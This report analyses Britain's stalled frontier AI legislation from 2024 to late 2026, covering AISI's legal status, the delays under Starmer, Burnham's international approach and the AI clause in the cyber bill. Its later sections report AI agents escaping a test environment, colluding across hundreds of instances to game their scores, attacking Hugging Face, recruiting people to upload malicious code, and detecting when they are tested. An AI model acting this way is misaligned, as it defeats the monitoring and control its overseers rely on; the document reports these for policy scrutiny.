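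There was no single code to put into law. Kyle later asked the committee to correct "the voluntary code" in the transcript to "the voluntary commitments agreed at the AI Safety Summits". The Bletchley and Seoul commitments did not oblige any company to give AISI a model, so if Parliament copied them into an Act, a company could obey it and still share almost nothing. Compulsory testing before release, as Kyle described it to the Lords, would be a new and much heavier duty, and he probably could not have introduced it while leaving the commitments unchanged.

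Lord Vallance, the science minister, made the position even less clear. In a Lords debate on 21 November, available in Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024), he confirmed that the government would introduce binding requirements and put AISI on a statutory footing. But in answer to a question about mandatory safety testing, he said that the existing voluntary model was "the correct one". He may only have meant to praise how AISI had worked so far, but Kyle had told another group of peers just over two weeks earlier that testing would become compulsory.

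Vallance also said the law would focus on systems "coming tomorrow, not the ones we have today". This probably made the bill seem less urgent. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, a 2026 commentary supporting the manifesto pledge, Ritchie accepts that the case for it in 2024 relied heavily on hypothetical future capabilities.

### The January 2025 response

On 13 January 2025 the government published its response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), a set of 50 recommendations by the technology investor Matt Clifford. Clifford had recommended that the government continue to support and expand AISI's research. Ministers agreed and went further, saying the government "intends to establish AISI as a statutory body." They also said DSIT would consult on legislation to deal with critical risks from the next generation of the most powerful models.

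This was a clear statement of intention in an official document, but it did not describe any powers for AISI. The delivery date beside it, "Spring 2025", covered the whole entry, including AISI's funding and the consultation. It was almost certainly not the date for a new statutory body, because ministers who had yet to consult on a bill in January could not have expected an Act by spring.

In *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, the campaign group ControlAI proposes turning AISI into an independent regulator that would license frontier developers, and argues that the government has already promised the move "from advisory to statutory body". The sentence uses "intends", which is a little weaker than "promised", but ControlAI is right that ministers had announced a statutory AISI. They had not announced a regulator, and the response does not mention licences.

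Ministers had given a quite different reason for the change three days earlier, in their reply to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's inquiry, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025). According to the law firm Burges Salmon, they said a statutory footing would strengthen AISI's role in "leading voluntary collaboration with AI developers". On that account, AISI would get its own Act, but companies could still refuse it access.

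### Either promise without the other

Parliament could put binding duties on developers without changing AISI. An Act could require companies to give a minister access to their models before release, and the minister could ask AISI's civil servants to test them. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 works similarly. Buyers of companies in certain sensitive sectors must notify the government, and a unit of civil servants that was not set up by statute examines the deals. A different body, such as an existing regulator, could also enforce the duties and ask AISI for technical advice.

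Parliament could also pass an Act that established AISI, set its objectives and protected its director from interference, without putting any duties on OpenAI or Google. This would give the institute the long-term future that Kyle wanted, but it would not keep the manifesto pledge, which was about regulating companies.

Kyle had reasons to combine the change in AISI's legal status with compulsory testing, since a body that tests models under a legal duty probably needs some distance from ministers. But compulsory testing would have given frontier developers more reason to object, because it could delay their releases. They had little to lose from the change in legal status.

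### What ministers left open

None of Labour's statements from the manifesto to January 2025 specified which models the law would cover. The phrase "handful of companies" indicated how many developers Labour expected to regulate, but not the threshold for including them. The Conservatives had suggested using computing power and capability tests. Labour ministers left the question to the planned consultation, as A&O Shearman's *UK Government response to report on governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records. They had also not settled which dangers the law should address, and the Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* warned that there was no consensus on which risks were most pressing and no certainty about how best to test for them.

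Ministers also did not name an enforcer. At the November hearing Lord Strasburger asked Kyle whether AISI or some international organisation would have "teeth to step in" if it found a model unsafe. Kyle did not answer the question, saying instead that he took the dangers seriously and was putting AISI on a statutory footing because it had been a success. He had described a duty to submit models for testing but no duty to act on the results, and he gave no penalty for a company that refused testing.

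How the law would treat foreign developers may have been the hardest gap to fill. Kyle described the frontier companies as American, apart from DeepMind, which is based in Britain but belongs to Google. He did not explain whether the law would cover any company that trained a model, any that offered one to British customers, or only those with an office in the country. He referred to "the relevant safety institute", which could have meant that American companies could satisfy the law by going to the American institute. He also did not say what would happen with a model that a foreign developer published for anyone to download, which people in Britain could use even if the developer did no business there.

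## Why had no frontier AI bill appeared by mid-2026?

Keir Starmer's government never said it had dropped the bill. Ministers kept saying they would legislate on AI, while the expected date moved from the end of 2024 to the summer of 2025 and then to the parliamentary session that began in May 2026. The best-documented reason for the delay is that ministers had not decided what the bill should contain. From June 2025 they also tied it to a copyright dispute they had not settled. A better-known explanation is that they wanted to please Donald Trump's administration. This fits the delay reported in February 2025 fairly well, but it comes mostly from anonymous Labour sources.

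### The consultation expected around the end of 2024

Ministers planned to consult before they legislated. In a Lords debate on 21 November 2024, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, the science minister, Lord Vallance, promised an "extensive consultation" as part of the AI bill, with contributions from industry, academics and peers. In January 2025 the government told a Commons committee that it would publish its proposals shortly, according to *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025), a note from SCL, a society for technology lawyers.

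On 21 July 2025, a year after the King's Speech, the Conservative peer Lord Holmes was still asking when the consultation on the bill would appear, according to Hansard (2025), the official record of Parliament. A consultation is fairly easy to produce, because the department only has to publish its proposals with a list of questions and wait, usually about two months, for replies. It does not need a vote in Parliament.

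Press reports later said that the bill had been due before Christmas 2024, but ministers don't seem to have promised this in public. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had spoken that autumn of legislating during the session or the parliament. Introducing a bill in December would also have been odd after a promise in late November to consult on it. The consultation, perhaps with a draft bill attached, was more likely what was delayed at Christmas.

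Kyle sounded committed to a bill when he gave evidence to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 3 December 2024, four weeks after Trump won the American election. According to the transcript, *Work of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2024), he said that nobody who understood the coming technology could "go on TV and justify" leaving it to a voluntary code. He wanted a short bill about a few companies, and told the MPs he did not want a law that tried to name every possible use of AI and got "bogged down".

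### The delay reported in February 2025

Vallance answered questions about the bill on two consecutive days in February 2025, during the third AI summit, held in Paris. According to Hansard, he told peers on 10 February that existing regulators and the data bill then before Parliament dealt with other kinds of AI, leaving frontier models as "the unregulated area". He said the government remained committed to legislation and was still refining its proposals.

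The next day the Labour MP Jon Pearce asked Vallance whether Trump's repeal of Joe Biden's executive order on AI had affected the drafting. According to the UK Parliament transcript, Vallance replied that "there is no Bill at the moment", only a series of discussions about what it might look like. He avoided the question about the repeal, but his reply made clear that the government still had no bill seven months after the King's Speech.

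At the Paris summit, the American vice-president, JD Vance, attacked Europe's "excessive regulation" and said governments should foster AI rather than strangle it. Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Many people saw the refusal as a gesture to Trump.

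Later that month The Guardian reported that ministers had put the bill off until at least the summer. City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays* says this account came from three Labour sources. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* attributes the delay to fears of a backlash from the new American administration.

The sources disagreed about how far the work had got. Computing quotes a senior Labour figure who said there were "no hard proposals in terms of what the legislation looks like". Another source suggested that a bill had been ready before Christmas but that ministers feared it would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. Both accounts could be true if officials had written a draft that ministers had not agreed to. The first is closer to what Vallance had told MPs on the record.

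Other outlets repeated the story, but they add little evidence because they were retelling The Guardian's report. *UK government expected to delay AI bill to align with the US* (2025), an early March note from the law firm Lewis Silkin, also relies on that report. The firm described the change as "possible" and expected the bill in the summer "if at all".

Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons science committee, publicly asked ministers whether the delay was a response to Vance's and Elon Musk's criticism of European regulation, according to TechRepublic's *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill to Appease*. Her committee had not established that this was the reason.

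Ministers did not confirm the reported reason. On 29 April, Lord Holmes asked whether the government would introduce a cross-sector AI law in 2025. Vallance gave no date, but said the government remained "committed to bringing forward AI legislation" and was still refining its proposals so that they would be proportionate (Hansard). He had said almost the same thing in February.

### The copyright dispute and the wider bill of June 2025

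By the summer a second argument about AI, over copyright, had overtaken the first. Developers train large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, on huge collections of text and images, much of which is under copyright. In December 2024 the government consulted on letting developers use this material unless the owner opted out. Musicians, writers and film-makers objected that this would reverse the normal rule, under which anyone who wants to copy a work must ask permission.

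The dispute reached Parliament through the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which mainly covered subjects such as digital identity, NHS information standards and a map of underground pipes and cables. Peers led by Baroness Kidron, a film director, tried to amend it to make AI developers disclose which copyrighted works they had used. The Lords inserted versions of this requirement, and the government used its Commons majority to remove them. The bill became law in June 2025 without the requirement, but ministers had to accept a duty to publish a report on copyright and AI, along with an economic assessment, within nine months.

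In the same month, The Guardian reported that Kyle now planned a more comprehensive AI bill for the next session. Tech Monitor's *UK defers AI regulation bill* attributes the plan to Kyle himself and says the new bill would cover both safety and copyright. This time the broad timetable came from a named minister, though unnamed sources supplied the likely date of the next King's Speech, May 2026. The delay was therefore at least a year.

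The change in the bill's scope was probably as important as the change of date. The previous autumn, Kyle had assured companies that he would not let others add measures to a narrow bill, but he was now proposing to add copyright, the most divisive question in British technology policy. Testing frontier models affected only a few companies, most of which were already cooperating, while copyright affected every publisher, record label and AI start-up in the country, and rights holders and AI companies wanted incompatible things.

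On 25 June an MP asked when the government would bring forward its AI proposals. Chris Bryant, the minister for data protection and telecoms, replied that it would do so "as soon as we have legislative proposals on AI". The MP then asked whether the legislation would impose a compulsory licensing system for creative works, and did not mention AISI or the testing of frontier models.

### The change of technology secretary

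Starmer moved Kyle to the business department in September 2025 and made Liz Kendall technology secretary. Supporters of the bill hoped a new minister would speed it up. *The stakes are too high for the AI Bill*, an opinion piece on PoliticsHome, called the appointment a "unique opportunity" and reminded her that Vallance had repeated the government's commitment to legislation that summer.

The next clear statement, in the Lords on 17 November, was weaker than anything Kyle or Vallance had said. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025) records the minister saying that the government did not speculate about bills in future sessions and that she "cannot confirm the timing of any such Bill". She promised to keep Parliament informed about "any consultations" before "any legislation". The government's April commitment to bring forward AI legislation had become a commitment to make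 sure that "the UK and its laws are ready" for AI, which it could do without passing a law on frontier models.

Lord Holmes compared this with the Conservatives' "wait and see" policy. Another peer, who advised a law firm on AI policy and chaired an authors' licensing society, asked whether the coming talks on copyright would be meaningless without a bill in 2026. The minister said it would be premature to decide the "nature or timing of legislation" until those talks were complete. The first meeting with peers was due the next day.

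The bill had already slipped twice under Kyle, and by June he had put it off to the following year. He had made most of the specific promises, and the government's language became vaguer after he left. The reshuffle may have made a further delay easier without having caused it.

### The King's Speech of 2026 and the lost testing plan

The parliamentary session that began in July 2024 lasted nearly two years. No frontier AI bill followed the King's Speech that opened the next session in May 2026, although Kyle had said he would introduce his wider bill in that session. On 20 May the Liberal Democrat technology spokesperson asked in the Commons, "Where is the Government's AI Bill?" and demanded guarantees that Labour's "latest internal drama" would not make Britain lose its economic opportunity.

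Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, did not say whether or when a bill would come. According to Westminster Brief, he pointed instead to the AI Opportunities Action Plan and said ministers had delivered 75% of it. Earlier in the session, another MP had asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach to testing, and he told her the government had "ongoing conversations on further policy".

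Those conversations may have been more serious than they sounded. On 18 September 2026, two months after Andy Burnham replaced Starmer, The Guardian reported that the previous government had worked on compulsory testing of models before release, but that the work was lost in the turmoil of its last months. Ministers had not announced this plan to Parliament. If the report is right, they defended voluntary testing in public while considering whether to replace it.

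The report is plausible, since AISI's results for the Claude Mythos preview that spring would have given ministers a good reason to look at compulsory testing again. But it appeared during a row about American companies withholding models from AISI, when former ministers and advisers had an interest in suggesting that they had been about to solve the problem. Considering a policy is also a long way from having a bill ready. In November 2024 Kyle had promised to make submitting models for testing a legal requirement, so even if the report is accurate, the government was only reconsidering that policy about a year and a half later.

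### Which explanations fit the dates

The simplest explanation is that ministers never finished the policy. Two ministers' statements support this. Vallance said in February 2025 that there was no bill, and Bryant implied in June that there were still no proposals. One of the unnamed Labour sources agrees with them. But the explanation is incomplete, because a government that badly wanted a bill could have settled its contents in a year, and it leaves out what kept ministers from doing so.

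Fear of annoying Washington is a plausible explanation for the delay in early 2025. Trump took office on 20 January, Vance spoke in Paris three weeks later, and the report of the delay followed within the month. Vallance told MPs that it would be "pretty pointless" for one country to have completely bespoke regulation. He had also told peers in November 2024 that the British approach was closer to the American one than to the EU's. At that time Biden's executive order still required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the US government. Trump's repeal of the order turned following Washington from a reason to legislate into a reason to wait.

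But no minister gave American pressure as the reason, and some of the dates don't fit that explanation well. The consultation had already failed to appear by Christmas, before Trump took office. On 13 January, a week before his inauguration, ministers said they intended to make AISI a statutory body. The wider bill of June 2025 is also hard to explain as a concession to Washington, since new copyright duties could have upset American companies more than testing they already accepted. The new administration probably made ministers more cautious, but it is much less likely to explain all the delays.

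The evidence that copyright delayed the bill is firmer, but it covers only the period from mid-2025. Kyle said the later bill would cover copyright, and in November 2025 the minister in the Lords said decisions on legislation should wait for the talks. She was answering a question about copyright, so she may not have meant that rules on frontier models had to wait too. Her statement also doesn't explain why ministers could not have gone ahead with Kyle's original short bill.

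Ministers may have feared that peers would try to add copyright to any AI bill. Kyle had complained in December 2024 that the Lords had just tabled 230 amendments to the data bill, and the worst of the copyright fight was still to come. A carefully written frontier safety bill might have kept copyright amendments out, because peers can normally only propose changes that are relevant to a bill's subject, but the data bill gave ministers good reason to doubt that this would work. This explanation is an inference from the sequence of events, and ministers did not give it themselves.

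Ministers' statements show that the government gave priority to growth. Vallance warned MPs that if you over-regulate fast-moving technologies "you kill them", although he added that missing a problem was dangerous too. In the Lords that November, a peer claimed that the EU's AI Act had contributed to a 20% fall in the formation of AI companies, and the minister told him he had made "an extremely good point" about how Britain regulates. The exchange shows the kind of argument ministers welcomed, but the comparison is weak evidence about a frontier AI bill because the EU's law covers far more companies than Labour had ever planned to regulate.

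A year earlier, however, the government had used investment as an argument for legislation. At its investment summit in October 2024, companies promised £63 billion, including £24.3 billion for AI. Vallance said industry leaders there wanted some guidelines because companies "do not have enough certainty". The claim that ministers later delayed the bill to avoid putting off investors comes from an unnamed source. That claim is hard to separate from the one about Trump, because most of the companies whose money the government wanted were American.

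Lack of parliamentary time is the least convincing explanation. The first session was about twice the usual length, and the missing consultation needed no time in Parliament. The government introduced its cyber security bill in November 2025, the same month that it declined to give a date for an AI bill. It also used the Crime and Policing Act 2026 to add powers over chatbots not covered by the existing rules on illegal content. Time may have been a constraint in the summer of 2026, when Starmer's government was collapsing, but by then the bill was well over a year late.

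Ministers were more open about their fear that a law would soon be out of date. Vallance told peers in February 2025 that he wanted an approach "future-proofed" against a fast-evolving technology. The next day, MPs asked him about DeepSeek, a Chinese company that had just released a cheap and powerful model. He said it showed that "more than a handful of companies" would build large language models. Labour's manifesto had promised to regulate a handful, so it was already looking less clear which companies the bill would need to cover.

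The risk that the bill would soon be outdated made it harder to draft, but this was a familiar problem, and Parliament could have left thresholds and technical details to regulations. The technology was also changing just as quickly in November 2024, when Kyle was confident he could legislate, so this risk does not explain why the bill slipped when it did.

### The ministers' defence of waiting

The government also argued that Britain could manage without a new law for now. In March 2025, when a peer asked about plans for an AI regulator, Lord Vallance replied that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, where the existing expert regulators were "best placed" to do it. By November the government was telling the Lords that AI was "already regulated" and that regulators were running schemes for companies to try out new products under supervision.

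Narayan gave the fullest version of this argument in May 2026. He said the government was building expertise through AISI, developing a private industry to check AI systems, and ensuring "robust regulation at the point of use". The argument has some merit, because a medical regulator knows more about a diagnostic tool than a general AI regulator would, and a new law could duplicate existing rules. Voluntary testing was also working better than it had in 2024.

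But point-of-use regulation doesn't answer the case for a frontier AI bill. Labour had proposed the bill because existing regulators do not cover the development of frontier models, which Vallance himself had called the unregulated area. Ministers began defending the existing system without claiming to have closed that gap. For frontier developers, their defence therefore depended almost entirely on voluntary testing, and so on companies continuing to give AISI access. Relying on that was reasonable in May 2026 but looked much worse by September. Even so, Narayan was still saying that autumn that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", according to *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026).

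## What is the Burnham government's position?

Andy Burnham's government wants countries to agree on common rules for frontier AI before Britain passes a law of its own. It has not ruled out a frontier AI bill but has given no date. Since July 2026 it has moved responsibility for AI closer to the prime minister, put more money into testing and cyber defence, and spoken about the dangers more bluntly than Keir Starmer's ministers did. By early December, none of these steps had imposed a legal duty on frontier developers.

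### The AI minister and the AI Taskforce

Burnham gave Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, a place at cabinet meetings. Narayan attends as a minister of state, the rank below secretary of state. In a speech at Imperial College London in October, he cited this place as evidence that the government takes the risks of AI seriously.

The new AI Taskforce reports directly to the prime minister. Its chair is Lord Vallance, who as Starmer's science minister repeatedly told Parliament that legislation was still coming. Narayan told MPs that the taskforce leads the government's wider work on AI, which includes economic growth and better public services as well as protection from the risks, but he did not say that it was preparing a bill.

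The government's plans were unclear at first. Saran (2026) reported in *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* that in July, after Burnham abolished DSIT, peers used an urgent question to press ministers on their funding and strategy for AI and science. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, expected Burnham to struggle to balance domestic priorities with a worsening geopolitical situation.

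Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised that problem in the Commons in September by asking Burnham about the model Anthropic had withheld from AISI. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had just estimated that there was a more than 10% chance that AI would threaten human survival within ten years. Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

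### The statement of 7 September

On 7 September Narayan told Parliament about a series of incidents over the summer, which OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had each reported. All the incidents involved AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves using software tools. One agent exploited an unknown software flaw to escape from an isolated test environment. In another case, hundreds of agents opened a channel to coordinate with each other over several days. Some agents tried to get real people to do things for them, such as uploading malicious code to the internet.

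Narayan said all this had happened in testing or development, in some cases with safeguards deliberately reduced. He thought existing best practice, along with thorough monitoring, would "almost certainly" have prevented it. If that is right, developers need to follow good practice, and a new law is needed only if they won't. Narayan proposed to look at a forthcoming statutory code of practice, the National Cyber Security Centre's technical guidance, and the centre's Cyber Assessment Framework, which is mainly for essential services.

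But he also said that the organisations affected by the incidents had all met their own countries' cyber security standards. This suggests that the main failures were at the organisations running the agents. Better standards for hospitals and power companies would do little to prevent those failures.

Narayan told MPs that "no country can address [the risks] alone". By the end of November this had become the government's main reason for not starting with a British law.

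### The promise to "legislate wherever necessary"

In his Imperial College speech on 12 October, Narayan promised, "We will legislate wherever necessary," and added that the government would not "look to law alone". The Cabinet Office's press release includes the same words, but the written statement he sent Parliament that day does not. The only legislation the statement mentions is the cyber bill, which ministers were considering strengthening against risks from AI.

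Narayan did not explain what would make a law necessary, so supporters and opponents of a frontier AI bill can both agree with him. The Conservatives had at least listed conditions for legislating in 2024, including doubts about whether companies would keep their voluntary promises.

He did use a historical example to argue that governments need expert institutions as well as laws. Parliament had passed laws to protect children working in Britain's mills, he said, but they achieved little because the state could not enforce them, so in 1833 it created a factory inspectorate with just four inspectors. This is a good argument for funding AISI but a poor one for leaving it without powers, because the inspectorate was created by an Act of Parliament that let inspectors enter mills and examine the people inside. AISI has far more expertise than the four inspectors had, but it has no right to enter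 any premises.

Narayan also asked developers to listen to their own scientists, investigate unexpected behaviour and hold back any system whose risks they could not adequately control. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 had already promised something similar to the last of these requests.

The practical measures he announced mostly concerned the government's own defences. In two pilot schemes, officials had used AI to find and deal with 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 collections of computer code across 18 departments. Narayan extended the programme. The government also planned a response to incidents involving AI agents. The Cabinet Office explained that a major incident could spread faster and more widely than the emergencies governments usually prepare for.

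His other proposal was about verification, which means independently checking a company's claims about how it develops and runs a model. Narayan wanted to find out whether British expertise in computer hardware could help. Verification could matter a lot for an international agreement, since governments are unlikely to accept limits on their own companies unless they can check that others are keeping to them.

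### New money

In September Narayan announced £115 million from the Defence Investment Plan for two new programmes. One covers AI biosecurity, meaning biological threats involving AI, and the other will build the government's ability to respond to incidents caused by AI agents. He did not say how the money would be divided. He also pointed to £210 million for the cyber security of public services and £90 million over three years for resilience in the wider economy.

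After the chancellor's £120 million for testing, research and standards in October, the government put £500 million in the autumn Budget towards frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), described this as additional to £200 million from the last spending review. It gave no breakdown, so it is unclear whether the £500 million includes October's £120 million or how much of it is for AISI.

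The two September programmes and the Budget money give the government new capacity, especially for dealing with attacks and accidents, but they do not change AISI's legal position.

### AISI's letter to the prime minister

The institute's leaders, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, warned Burnham in a four-page letter dated 29 November that companies were now using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. Burnham asked them to publish the letter the next day.

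AISI published a *Technical primer* on the subject alongside the letter. The primer defines "AI R&D automation" as handing over more of the research work to AI, such as writing code and running experiments. This can create a feedback loop in which better models do more research and the research produces better models. "Recursive self-improvement" is the extreme case, in which AI develops its successors with no human involvement. AISI considers it uncertain how far or how fast this will go, and notes reasons why progress could slow.

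In the letter, De Zoete and Burnikell were similarly cautious about the overall risk. They wrote that they believed AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they "remain highly uncertain". They were firmer about today's safety techniques, writing that "there is no reliable evidence" these will be adequate for much more capable systems (quoted in Self (2026), *Burnham*, a report for Politics.co.uk).

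The fullest account of their evidence is ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post that mixes the letter's figures with the blogger's own opinions. According to the post, OpenAI told AISI or the public that each of its researchers now directs almost six eight-hour days of work by AI agents for every day of their own, up from half a day at the start of the year. Without human help, agents complete nearly half of the research tasks that last several hours. Anthropic estimates that AI leads 26% of its research and development, up from under 1% in February. These are the companies' own figures, and they are a better measure of how much work AI does than of how much faster models improve as a result. The independent evaluator METR estimated from internal data that improvement had become about twice as fast.

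Progress in cyber-attacks is easier to measure, because AISI tests it directly. The institute had found that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete by itself was doubling every eight months. *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the doubling time had fallen to under five months by February 2026, and that the strongest models since then were improving faster still. Over a year, tasks get nearly three times longer if their length doubles every eight months, and more than five times longer if it doubles every five.

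The letter's evidence on oversight bears most directly on AISI's own work. Ai-monitor gives these figures from it:

- About 30,000 agents work at once on Anthropic's internal platform. Automated monitoring flags around 100,000 records of their activity, and people look at only about 50 of them.
- OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra recognised that it was being tested in 85% of AISI's test runs, even though the testers had tried to disguise them.
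- When AISI used the same model to check another model's behaviour, it missed 19% of known rule violations. It missed 51% when it could also read the other model's written reasoning.
- In July, around 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other worked together for five days to manipulate their own scores. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI found out only when Hugging Face reported the break-in.

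A model that detects that it is being tested may behave better than it does in use, so AISI could have access to every new model and still get misleading results. Ai-monitor reports that companies use their most capable models internally for months before release, and argues that rules which start at release therefore come too late. This is a serious objection to the bill Peter Kyle described in 2024, which would have required testing before release. A law written now would probably have to cover models that companies use only internally.

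Press accounts of the letter don't mention AISI requesting legal powers, and neither do the passages that Burnham read to MPs. AISI's primer covers steps developers could take and evidence that would help governments and the public keep track. The lack of a reported request is weak evidence of what AISI's leaders think of a law, because they are officials in a government department and it would be unusual for them to demand legislation in a letter that the prime minister was about to publish.

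De Zoete and Burnikell's closing warning weakens the government's case for waiting. They wrote that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration "may only become available once it is already under way". If ministers wait to legislate until they can see that a bill is necessary, they may not have time to pass one.

### Burnham's evidence to the Liaison Committee

Burnham discussed the letter on 30 November with the Liaison Committee, the group of Commons select committee chairs that questions the prime minister several times a year. A cyber-attack had taken Department for Work and Pensions services offline the week before, and he said its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI tools. Organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined.

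Burnham called recursive self-improvement a "dangerous tipping point" and said that people must always keep control of AI systems. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) attributes to AISI the view that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months". In the transcript Byrne published in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), those words are Burnham's own comment between two quotations from the letter, and the passages he quoted are more guarded.

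Burnham proposed four principles as the start of an international conversation:

1. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene.
2. Developers should be open with governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing the risks, possibly by working inside the companies.
4. AI should be a force for good, and developers should keep powerful models away from bad actors.

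Liam Byrne, whose business committee had published its own report on AI security two weeks earlier, asked whether the companies would accept this. He pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence in an outside evaluator's report. Burnham replied that he had been talking to the leading companies and that some people there thought "intervention is needed". He had spoken two days earlier to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and planned to speak to Sam Altman of OpenAI. Concern among some people in the industry does not show that companies would open themselves to scrutiny when they would prefer not to, which is what Byrne had asked about.

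Burnham also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. Its decisions can bind the whole government, so it could settle disagreements between departments about what a bill should contain. That day he also asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent testing, but they did not have to do either.

When a member of the Liaison Committee asked about a dedicated AI bill, Burnham indicated that countries should agree on common principles before Britain legislated further. He said the cyber bill offered ways to add new requirements but accepted that it did not fully deal with the wider problems of AI. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), from the trade publication Business Quarter, paraphrased his answer, so his exact words may have been more or less definite. Burnham followed up with a two-page letter, *PM letter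 to Liaison Committee on AI* (2026), which Downing Street published that evening.

### The G20 plan and the timing of a bill

In 2027, Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China. Burnham wants G20 leaders to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at their summit that November. AISI is to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where the United States hands over the presidency. Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other countries.

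There are good reasons to start with an international agreement. Nearly all the companies a British law would target are American, and the trouble over model access in September showed how much depends on the US government. Narayan argued in his October speech that no country can isolate itself when developers release increasingly capable models for anyone to download. An agreement between governments could cover companies with no office in Britain, and it would spare developers from following different rules in each country.

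An agreement that has any effect will be hard to get. G20 leaders work by consensus, and their declarations are not legally binding. Britain refused to sign the Paris summit's declaration in 2025. Burnham's four principles are broad enough that governments could accept all of them without agreeing who counts as an independent expert or what happens when a company refuses to give one access.

Britain would need legislation even if the compact were very successful, because an international agreement does not by itself create duties for companies in British law. Seeking agreement first is therefore mainly a decision about when to legislate, and it could mean a long wait. The cyber bill, introduced in November 2025, was still before Parliament a year later. A frontier AI bill introduced after the Manchester summit and moving at the same speed would become law in late 2028 at the earliest, and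 the next general election is due by the summer of 2029.

Ministers could shorten this timetable by consulting on a bill during 2027 and having a draft ready for the summit. Burnham told MPs that the world could not wait until November 2027 to act, but he seems to have meant safeguards in general, and he gave no earlier date for a law. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, suggests, based on Burnham's first four months in office, that the timetable could shift dramatically.

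### Where ministers differ

Narayan's condition for a law was necessity, which could arise at any time, while Burnham's was international agreement on principles, which depends on other governments. The two conditions would conflict if a law became obviously necessary before the G20 had agreed on any principles, and neither man has said which would take priority.

The government has also been inconsistent about whether existing law is enough. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for a comprehensive AI law with duties that depend on the level of risk. In October Narayan told Parliament that the country "cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage the risks of their own technology. Business Quarter reports that the government's response to the committee on 20 November emphasised the role of existing specialist regulators, much as Starmer's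 ministers had. Ten days later Burnham conceded that even the cyber bill would leave wider problems unsolved.

These statements are weaker than those of Starmer's government in 2025, when it still promised AI legislation and a statutory AISI. Narayan mentioned neither plan in his written statements of September and October. On 6 December Burnham's colleague Jonathan Reynolds went further and rejected a law on testing.

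## What does the AI clause in the cyber bill do?

The clause would let ministers make regulations for investigating security failures that may have happened because someone lost oversight or control of an AI agent. It is part of the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill, which is mainly about protecting services such as electricity and water from cyber-attacks. Ministers added the clause in October 2026, and by early December it was the closest the government had come to taking legal powers over frontier AI. The bill was not yet law then, and the clause would have no practical effect until ministers made the regulations. The clause does not require developers to submit models for testing before release.

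### The existing rules and what the bill changes

The bill amends the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018, which implemented an EU directive in the UK. The regulations cover large operators in energy, transport, health, drinking water and digital infrastructure. A water company, for example, is covered if it supplies at least 200,000 people. The regulations also cover online marketplaces, search engines and cloud computing services. All these organisations must protect the computer systems their services depend on and report serious incidents to a regulator, which can inspect them and fine them up to £17 million.

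The bill extends the rules to data centres, to companies that control large amounts of electricity demand, and to managed service providers, which run other organisations' IT. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting)*, a transcript of the Commons committee's debate, focuses on large and medium-sized managed service providers. Those controlled by public authorities are exempt because they already have to follow the government's own cyber security strategy. Regulators could also designate individual suppliers as "critical", and the dispute about foreign AI companies concerns this power.

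The bill does not cover government departments, so it would not have applied to the November attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. Written evidence to the parliamentary committee called the exclusion of the public sector an "accountability gap".

The bill would require operators to report more incidents, and to report them sooner. At present an operator has 72 hours to report an incident, and only has to if the incident has significantly affected its service. Under the bill it would send a short notification within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The National Cyber Security Centre would receive both. The duty would also cover significant security breaches that had not yet disrupted anything, which matters for AI agents because an agent can gain unauthorised access long before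 it does any damage.

### How AI got into the bill

The Conservatives first raised the subject on 5 February 2026, when their technology spokesman, Ben Spencer, proposed that incident reports should state whether an autonomous or machine-learning system had failed in a way not seen before in that sector. His amendment, in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026), included cases where someone had "mitigated or prevented" the harm, so one water company's near miss could have warned the others. Eight months later, in October, Narayan told Parliament that the government was considering how near misses could be "identified and reported", so ministers had come round to at least the general idea.

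Woollacott (2026), in *UK gov floats new essential services measures*, reported in August that the government was considering other additions to the bill, including a ban on buying from risky vendors. Such a ban could affect a foreign AI company without putting any legal duty on it, because its British customers would have to stop buying from it.

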